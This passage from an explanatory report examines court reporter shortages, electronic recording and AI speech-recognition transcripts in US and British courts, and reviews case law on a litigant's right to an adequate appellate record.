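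Those litigants had to choose between a postponement and a hearing without a record. A postponement could last months, and the court might have no reporter at the next hearing either. A legal aid lawyer in San Diego said more than half of her organisation's clients in this position went ahead without a reporter. The Family Violence Appellate Project, a nonprofit that helps with appeals, said it had turned away dozens of abuse survivors because their hearings had no record.

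In late 2024 the courts in Los Angeles, Santa Clara and Contra Costa counties began to allow recording despite the ban. A judge first had to make six findings, including that the case involved a fundamental right and that further delay would be unjust. In December 2024 the Family Violence Appellate Project and Bay Area Legal Aid asked the California Supreme Court to order those three courts and San Diego's to allow recording more widely.

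The four courts put up little opposition in the case. At the hearing in June 2026, their lawyer, Mark Yohalem, called the shortage a "constitutional crisis", according to Bloomberg Government's *California High Court Mulls Bid For More Electronic Recordings* (2026). The courts mainly objected to a new obligation and would have preferred permission to record.

The Supreme Court unanimously imposed the obligation. Guerrero relied on the in forma pauperis doctrine, the courts' old power to remove financial obstacles for people who cannot afford to litigate. California judges had already used it to excuse poor litigants from charges required by statute. In 1974, for example, the court let a litigant obtain an injunction without posting the bond required by law. Under these precedents, the legislature could take away this power only by saying so very plainly. The ban on recording did not mention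 people who had no other way to get a record, so the court read an exception into it.

The duty applies only when a litigant asks for a record and cannot afford a private reporter. If the court can supply a reporter, the ban on recording still applies. The litigant does not have to be destitute, since many people who can pay ordinary court fees cannot pay thousands of dollars for a reporter. Unlike the three local orders, the duty covers all types of civil case.

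The court did not decide whether the US or California constitution requires a record, but it said it would have "serious doubts" about any attempt by the legislature to take the power away. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026), a blog post from an appellate law firm, called this a "not-too-subtle warning". The post also pointed out that a recording still has to be transcribed, and that the court did not settle when a poor litigant can have this done for free.

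Court reporters' organisations, including a branch of the Service Employees International Union, had objected that recordings were a poor substitute. Several reporters and a family lawyer said that microphones missed some speakers, long passages were unintelligible and the staff monitoring the equipment had other work to do. The organisations also wanted the court to dismiss the case because the cause of the shortage was in dispute. Guerrero replied that the cause did not matter to a litigant who had no record. She wrote that an electronic record "is better than no record at all" and that standard procedures could reduce the problems with quality.

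The ruling concerns audio recording and does not authorise any court to use speech recognition for the official record. Its argument about quality also does not fully apply to machine transcripts, because their errors can read smoothly, whereas the gaps in a bad recording are audible. For a litigant who would otherwise have no record, a machine transcript is clearly an improvement only if the court also keeps the recording.

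The ruling could still increase demand for the software. Someone may want a transcript of any recorded hearing, and court reporters, who are among the people who could type it, are in short supply.

Courts responded quickly to the ruling. Santa Clara's presiding judge withdrew the court's narrower order on 14 August, and the court said it would follow the ruling (Santa Clara County Superior Court, *Rescission of General Order Regarding Electronic Recording in Specified Proceedings*, 2026). In Los Angeles, people in certain cases can now request an official audio record if no official reporter is available and they cannot afford a private one (Dangelantonio, *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings*, LAist, 4 November 2026).

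The legislature had several chances to settle the matter first. Unions defeated a 2023 bill to allow recording in all civil cases. In 2025 the unions themselves sponsored a bill to allow more recording for three years, but the body that makes policy for California's courts said it was too restrictive. The bill died in the state Senate without a vote. Its author, Diane Papan, brought it back in the summer of 2026 and withdrew it before a vote.

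### North Dakota

North Dakota has gone further than California towards machine-made transcripts, but it was debating a policy change rather than a controlled test. In November 2024 the state court administrator, Sally Holewa, proposed recording the audio of every hearing from 1 January 2026. State-employed reporters would no longer collect page fees, and poor defendants could get transcripts free. The recordings could later be transcribed with speech recognition. The state Supreme Court's rulemaking committee backed the changes unanimously in early 2025, according to Government Technology's *N.D. State Committee Sets Stage for AI Court Transcriptions* (2025).

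Holewa's best argument was about fees. Reporters once had to buy their own equipment, and page fees helped them recover the cost. The state took over the equipment in the 1990s and planned to end the fees by 1997, but the fees continued. The court system also paid them, because its own lawyers often ordered transcripts. Holewa estimated that a proposed increase of $2 a page would cost the courts and two other state bodies about $45,000 a year.

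All the judges in three of the state's judicial districts opposed the plan. They feared inaccurate transcripts and the release of confidential details that reporters normally remove. They also said that servers and the recording system in Bismarck and Mandan were down for hours on 27 November 2024, and that hearings continued because court reporters were there to take the record. This is the best-documented outage in any of the recent disputes, and it shows the value of a backup, but the speech recognition software played no part in it.

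Opponents also gave the committee two transcripts of the same hearing in Bismarck, one by a certified reporter and one by an outside vendor's software. Comparing transcripts of the same hearing is a sound method, but one hearing chosen by one side cannot show how the software usually performs. Kayla Richards, president of the state's court reporters' association, said machine transcripts were "not even close to being accurate", failed to identify speakers and handled heavy accents poorly.

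Richards also mentioned an earlier state-sponsored pilot that aimed for 93% accuracy. Even if the software had reached that target, it would have made about 17 errors on a 250-word page, or 3,500 in a 200-page day. That accuracy might be good enough for a draft but not for an official record.

Holewa said the software could not yet replace official records and that people would continue to prepare the transcripts for the time being. She cited Alaska, Connecticut, Maine, New Hampshire and Utah as states that had used private transcription companies for years without problems. Their experience supports recording hearings and outsourcing the typing, which North Dakota had also been doing for some time, but it is not evidence about speech recognition.

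### Kansas and Alabama

The only known account of the Kansas courthouse test is the one Cindy Isaacsen gave to FedScoop. It does not include the product's name, how many outages the system had or how long they lasted. Its example of a witness having to repeat distressing testimony was hypothetical.

An outage matters most if it destroys testimony. If speech recognition fails but the recording continues, the court can produce the text afterwards and nobody has to testify again. If the recording also fails and no reporter is present, the testimony is lost. A useful log would therefore record whether the audio survived each failure and how long the hearing stopped. It would also include the days when a court lost time because a reporter was ill or late.

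On 30 June 2026, Alabama's Supreme Court ordered a pilot project to improve audio recording and transcription technology in trial courts. Nathan Wilson, who administers the state's courts, told judges that the project was meant to address a shortage of court reporters, not to replace any current official reporter. The project was disputed before it had produced any results. At a lawyers' conference, the Alabama Court Reporters Association handed out stickers that read "No AI in my courtroom", and many circuit judges wore them.

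That account comes from the association's president, Karen Strickland, in The JCR's *No AI in my courtroom* (2026). Strickland accepts that AI can be a useful supplement but warns that the pilot could lead to lost jobs and unexpected costs. The judges' support is relevant because they use the record every day. But if many of them refuse to take part, the pilot will mostly measure the software in the courtrooms of judges who like it.

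### England and Wales

The British study announced in April 2026 comes closest to what the task force would need. HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts of England and Wales, is examining whether the Ministry of Justice's own tool, Justice Transcribe, can produce Crown Court transcripts that meet the required standard of accuracy. The Crown Court tries serious crimes, and private contractors now make its transcripts. The study will also look at time and cost, according to Law Society Gazette's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts* (2026).

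The research is meant to help victims, who have had to pay hundreds or even thousands of pounds for an exact record of what was said in court. New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026) reported that transcripts can also take weeks. Sir Brian Leveson had recommended the research in his review of the criminal courts, published that February. The contracts with transcription companies are reportedly due for renewal in 2027, so the ministry has a practical reason to want an answer soon.

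The ministry does not appear to have published any accuracy results from the study. The results available for Justice Transcribe come from other work:

| Setting | Reported result | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration and Asylum Chamber | Less administrative work and faster preparation of decisions | Help for judges, with no figures |
| Probation service, early pilot | 75% less time spent on notes; staff rating of 4.5 out of 5 | Time and satisfaction |
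| Probation service, audit case study | An estimated 450,000 staff hours a year could be saved | Projected time |

The first two results come from the ministry's Justice AI Unit, which made the public case for the tool. The third comes from the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, a case study published in October 2026. Scottish Legal News' *England* reported the estimate of hours. The audit office is independent of the ministry, so its estimate deserves more weight. But a probation officer needs accurate notes of a meeting, not every word of it, and an officer who took part in the meeting can correct the notes from memory, unlike a typist working on a trial.

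Ministers have been careful about using AI transcripts more widely. Sackman said in January that the courts service would first have to arrange for people to review the transcripts and decide what status they had as evidence. It would also need procedures for finding errors, letting the parties challenge them and making corrections, according to Solicitor News. Sackman did not say how those procedures would work.

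### The National Center for State Courts

NCSC's autumn 2026 study of AI-assisted transcription identified risks as well as benefits such as better accessibility, according to the Williamsburg Independent. In a summer 2026 survey of state courts by NCSC and the Thomson Reuters Institute, just over 10% of respondents said their court had built AI tools into its work, and another 17% said it planned to within a year. More than 70% reported no such plans.

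Some judges are adopting AI faster than their courts. One told the researchers, "I no longer have a clerk due to funding issues", and described using several AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare them with the law. That judge may well check the text carefully, but a survey of courts' official purchases would not capture tools that judges adopt on their own initiative. Many respondents evidently know the risks, since two-thirds considered AI errors and data security barriers to adoption.

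### What remains unmeasured

The trials have produced little evidence on most of the questions in the U.S. Senate text.

| Subject in the bill | Evidence from working courts | Still unmeasured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | One North Dakota hearing transcribed both ways; a British study under way | Errors by reporters, software and corrected drafts in the same hearings |
| Accents and speech impediments | Complaints about heavy accents in North Dakota | Error rates for each group in real hearings |
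| Litigants' costs | Published page fees | Whether cheaper drafting lowers the fees |
| Court spending | Cost estimates from North Dakota; time savings in Ohio and Britain | Total cost, including correction, software and storage |
| Disruption | An outage of several hours in North Dakota; unspecified ones in Kansas | Failure rates for each method, and how often testimony is lost |
| Labels and version data | None | Whether they lead anyone to check the audio |

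Most of the results are for time saved, because that is easy to measure and matters to the managers who pay for the pilots. This figure is misleading on its own, because a corrector who skims the draft saves more time than one who listens to the whole recording. Any trial that reports hours saved should also have someone other than the corrector check a sample of the finished transcripts against the audio.

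California could supply much of the missing evidence at low cost. Its courts are now recording hearings that previously had no record, and some litigants will order transcripts. With the courts' permission and suitable protection for family cases, researchers could run speech recognition on the same recordings, count the errors and time the corrections. They could not easily compare the software with a reporter in the courtroom, because California law still bans recording in most civil cases when a reporter is available. North Dakota would suit that comparison better if it recorded every hearing as planned, because reporters would also be taking down some of those hearings.

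## Whether litigants have a right to an accurate record

The U.S. Senate text treats "the litigant's right to an accurate official court record" as an existing constitutional right. The Supreme Court has never recognised a right that broad. Its decisions entitle some litigants, mainly poor people appealing criminal convictions, to a record good enough for the appeal, but not to one without mistakes. The decisions do not cover most civil litigants.

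### What the Supreme Court has decided

The earliest of these decisions is *Griffin v. Illinois* (1956). Griffin and a co-defendant, both convicted of armed robbery, needed a transcript for a full appeal and could not afford one. Illinois gave free transcripts only to poor defendants sentenced to death. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the two men. Under the main opinion, a state need not offer appeals at all, but if it does, it cannot shut out people too poor to buy a transcript. Justice Frankfurter, who agreed with the result, noted that the federal courts had heard almost no criminal appeals for nearly a hundred years.

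The right in *Griffin* is therefore mainly a right to equal treatment. Under the main opinion, Illinois would not have to buy a stenographer's transcript every time if it could find another way to give poor defendants an adequate appeal.

In *Draper v. Washington* (1963), the Supreme Court explained what could replace a transcript. A trial judge had refused free transcripts to men serving two consecutive 20-year terms for robbery, because he thought their complaints about the trial were frivolous. When the judge asked for details, Draper said he could not give any without a transcript. The Court held that a state may offer "an equivalent report of the events at trial", such as a statement of facts that both sides agree on or a full narrative based on the judge's notes. The judge's own summary was not enough. He had written it nearly three months after the trial, and it gave his conclusions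 instead of the testimony.

In *Mayer v. City of Chicago* (1971), the Court extended the rule to minor offences. Mayer had received two $250 fines, and his transcript would have cost about $300. The Court said he was entitled to a "record of sufficient completeness", which does not always mean a full verbatim transcript. But if the grounds of appeal plausibly require a complete transcript, the state must show that something less would be enough. The Court held that saving the state money was irrelevant.

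On the same day, the Court ruled against a defendant in *Britt v. North Carolina* (1971). Britt's murder trial had ended without a verdict, and he wanted a free transcript to prepare for the second trial. The Court considered how valuable the transcript would be to him and whether he had an alternative. It assumed the transcript would be valuable but found that he had an alternative, because the small town's court reporter, a friend of the local lawyers, would have read his notes to Britt's lawyer if asked. The Court stressed that these were "narrow circumstances".

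None of these four cases was about mistakes in a transcript, but *Chessman v. Teets* (1957) came closer. The court reporter at Caryl Chessman's California trial died before he had finished transcribing his notes, and a substitute completed the transcript. The trial judge approved it in proceedings where Chessman, who had been sentenced to death, was neither present nor represented. The Supreme Court held that this denied him due process, or fair procedure, but it did not decide whether the transcript was accurate.

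These decisions give the bill's phrase some support. A transcript that reverses a crucial answer is hardly an "equivalent report" of the trial, and *Chessman* suggests that a defendant must have a say when a court settles a disputed record. But an adequate record and a fair chance to correct it are much less than a guarantee of accuracy. Court reporters make mistakes too, so no method of making the record would pass if the task force took the bill's wording literally.

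The decisions would matter most if a state gave poor defendants unchecked machine text while people who could pay got a court reporter's transcript. Under *Mayer*, the state might have to show that the machine text was good enough for the particular appeal. A draft corrected against the audio should easily meet that standard. Unchecked text might be adequate for an appeal about the validity of a law but not for one about the strength of the evidence. The state would have a better case if it also supplied the recording, since the defence lawyer could then check any doubtful answer.

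### The presumption that a transcript is correct

By statute, a certified federal court transcript is presumed correct, and the presumption is no weaker if the signer checked the text carelessly. It would therefore probably cover machine-generated text that a clerk skimmed and certified.

The same statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets anyone inspect the "original notes or other original records" at the clerk's office free of charge. This is useful for checking a stenotype reporter's transcript against the notes. In the narcotics case with the phantom "Bob", the reporter's notes contained the right word. But if a court treated machine text as the original record and kept no audio, anyone who inspected the original would find the same error as in the transcript.

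In its white paper, NCRA objects on different grounds, arguing that a transcript prepared by someone other than the person who recorded the hearing does not comply with Rule 80 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. This argument is weak because the rule, as quoted in the white paper, is about how to prove stenographically reported testimony at a later trial, and the statute on court reporters expressly lets another designated individual certify a transcript.

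### Correcting or rebuilding the record

Rule 10 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure has separate procedures for a faulty transcript and a missing one. Under Rule 10(e), the trial court can add what the transcript omits or correct what the reporter "erroneously transcribed", as the Fourth Circuit put it in *United States v. Greenwell* (1969). In *Butler v. United States* (1951), which interpreted an earlier version of the rule, the D.C. Circuit said the trial court cannot use this procedure to create a record that nobody made at the time.

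Rule 10(e) does not specify how much proof a correction requires or how long a court must keep the audio or notes. In *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 10(e)* (2026), Castro, writing as a private individual, asked the federal judiciary to fill these gaps. Castro accepts that courts should reject most challenges to transcripts or resolve them informally.

Litigants can also have difficulty getting access to the source material. In *United States v. Burton D. Linne*, a Fourth Circuit case from the 1980s, a defendant asked to review the court reporter's notes and audiotapes of his trial. The trial court refused, but allowed him to report specific errors once he had the transcript. That approach works badly for speech recognition errors that read smoothly, because a lawyer may need the audio to find them, whereas gaps and nonsense are visible in the transcript.

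If there is no transcript, Rule 10(c) lets the appellant write a statement to replace it, and the other side has 14 days to object. *Litigant Beware*, an article from the law firm Carlton Fields, describes a 2016 Third Circuit decision under which a party who refuses to help rebuild the record can lose the right to make certain arguments. The *Savage Cert Petition* (2021), a request for Supreme Court review, complained that the same court required an appellant to declare first that he did not remember what had happened.

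Memory often can't fill the gaps in a trial record. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Carrazana*, the court had lost a voice writer's tapes of parts of a trial. The defendant could not recall what had happened in the missing parts he had attended. His trial lawyer could not remember the bench conferences or the preliminary proceedings, even after rereading his notes and some of the transcript.

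### When a faulty record leads to a new trial

The federal appeals courts disagree about when a defendant with an incomplete transcript should get a new trial. The most generous rule comes from the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Selva* (1977). The court reporter at Henry Selva's trial fell ill before the closing arguments and switched on a tape recorder, but it malfunctioned, so nobody had a record of them. Selva's new lawyer on appeal could not point to any error in arguments he had neither heard nor read.

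The Fifth Circuit ordered a new trial. It held that a defendant with a new lawyer on appeal only has to show that a "substantial and significant" part of the record is missing. A defendant who keeps the same trial lawyer must show specific prejudice, meaning that the gap harmed the appeal, because that lawyer should know what went wrong at trial. Small gaps do not justify a new trial in either case.

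*United States v. John Anthony*, a later decision applying *Selva*, called "a complete and accurate transcript" imperative for a defendant with a new lawyer. That phrase is close to the bill's wording, but the decision applies only to some criminal appeals and only in courts that follow *Selva*.

Other courts require defendants to show specific prejudice even if the lawyer is new. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1990) defended that approach in the case of Jeffrey Antoine, a convicted bank robber. His court reporter had mislaid her notes for years, and a substitute prepared the transcript from those that were found. Antoine said it was incomplete and garbled in many places. The Ninth Circuit told the trial court to find out whether the defects had harmed his appeal, rather than ordering a new trial.

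The department had an interest in keeping the conviction, but its brief shows that judges had doubts about *Selva* too. The Sixth Circuit had rejected the rule, and another Fifth Circuit panel had called it "anomalous" because a defendant could benefit just by changing lawyers. The rule has nevertheless survived, and the Eleventh Circuit was still citing *Selva* as authority in 2014.

Defendants who discover an error after their appeal ends face a much harder test. In 1992, the Fifth Circuit said they must show a fundamental defect that results in a miscarriage of justice, or something similarly serious. This is another reason to keep audio longer than an appeal normally takes.

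All these cases involved human reporters, and most were about missing passages. A court would have to decide how far the same tests apply to a machine transcript that looks complete but is wrong.

### How an appeal could turn on a missing "not"

Suppose a federal court uses speech recognition to produce the official record of a robbery trial. The prosecution asks the only eyewitness whether she recognised the defendant. She answers, "I did not recognise him," but the transcript, which a clerk certifies, reads, "I did recognise him." The only other evidence is that the defendant's phone was near the shop. The jury convicts him. His new lawyer wants to argue on appeal that the evidence was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict. The eyewitness's answer in the transcript puzzles her, and the trial lawyer tells her the transcript is wrong.

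**If the court kept the audio,** the new lawyer asks the trial judge to correct the record under Rule 10(e). The judge plays the recording from the witness's microphone, hears "not" and corrects the transcript. The appeal judges then decide whether the phone evidence alone was enough to convict. If it was not, they overturn the conviction and the prosecution cannot try him again; otherwise, the conviction stands. The mistake in the transcript does not itself justify a new trial, because the jurors heard what the witness said.

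If the court deleted the audio, the new lawyer has to rely on the trial lawyer's memory, any notes the judge took and the rest of the transcript. If the prosecutor admitted in his closing speech that the witness had not recognised the defendant, the judge would probably correct the transcript. But if nobody mentioned the answer again and the judge does not remember it, the transcript would probably stand, because it is presumed correct. The appeal judges would then read that the only eyewitness recognised the defendant, and the argument that the evidence was weak would almost certainly fail.

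The lawyer could ask for a new trial instead. Under *Selva*, she would have to persuade the court that one missing word was a "substantial and significant" omission. The word is crucial, but the courts that follow *Selva* have mostly granted new trials when whole speeches or transcripts were lost. Elsewhere, she would have to show specific prejudice by proving that the witness said "not", which she cannot do without the audio. Draper was in a similar position when the judge asked him for details that only a transcript could supply.

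The tenant whose transcript dropped the same word from her answer about the police search would be better off. The judge excluded the evidence because he believed her testimony, so he would have good reason to doubt a transcript in which she let the police in, whereas a jury gives no reasons for its verdict that could reveal such an error.

### State courts and civil cases

The Supreme Court's decisions on poor defendants bind state courts, but the federal statute and Rule 10 do not. Each state has its own procedures for a faulty record. *Ask an appellate attorney*, an article from Michigan's public appellate defenders (SADO), says that transcripts go missing often enough in the state that a court rule sets out how to recreate them. The article also warns that a missing transcript rarely helps the defendant, because it makes trial errors harder to prove.

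The California Supreme Court has explained that state law expressly allows a new criminal trial if a substantial part of the reporter's notes is lost or destroyed. That wording does not clearly cover a machine-generated transcript that is complete but wrong. Alabama's courts have quoted the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *Selva* with approval.

The Constitution gives civil litigants much less protection than it gives criminal defendants. The main exception is *M. L. B. v. S. L. J.* (1996), in which a Mississippi judge had permanently ended a mother's legal relationship with her two children. To appeal, she had to pay $2,352.36 in advance, including $1,900 for a 950-page transcript. The judge's order did not describe the evidence against her, so only the transcript could show whether there was enough to support the decision. The Supreme Court held that Mississippi had to provide the record even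 though she could not afford it. The majority compared her to a criminal defendant because the state was taking something fundamental from her.

The Court left in place the rule that a state may usually charge for a civil appeal even if the litigant cannot pay. The table shows how much a litigant's rights depend on the court and the type of case.

| Litigant | Main source of protection | What the litigant can expect |
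| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor defendant appealing a state conviction | US Constitution | A record adequate for the appeal, or an equivalent |
| Defendant in a federal criminal case | Federal statute and Rule 10, as well as the Constitution | A verbatim record of proceedings in open court and a way to correct it |
| Poor parent appealing the permanent loss of parental rights | US Constitution | A record adequate for the appeal |
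| Party to another civil case in a federal trial court | Federal statute and Rule 10 | A verbatim record, unless the parties and the judge agree to do without one |
| Party to another civil case in a state court | State law | Depends on the state; sometimes no verbatim record |

The bill's phrase is therefore least accurate for the last group, which includes most tenants facing eviction. California's order to record hearings for people who cannot afford a reporter is based on the state courts' powers, not on the US Constitution. To get similar protection in other states, the task force would have to persuade their legislatures and courts.
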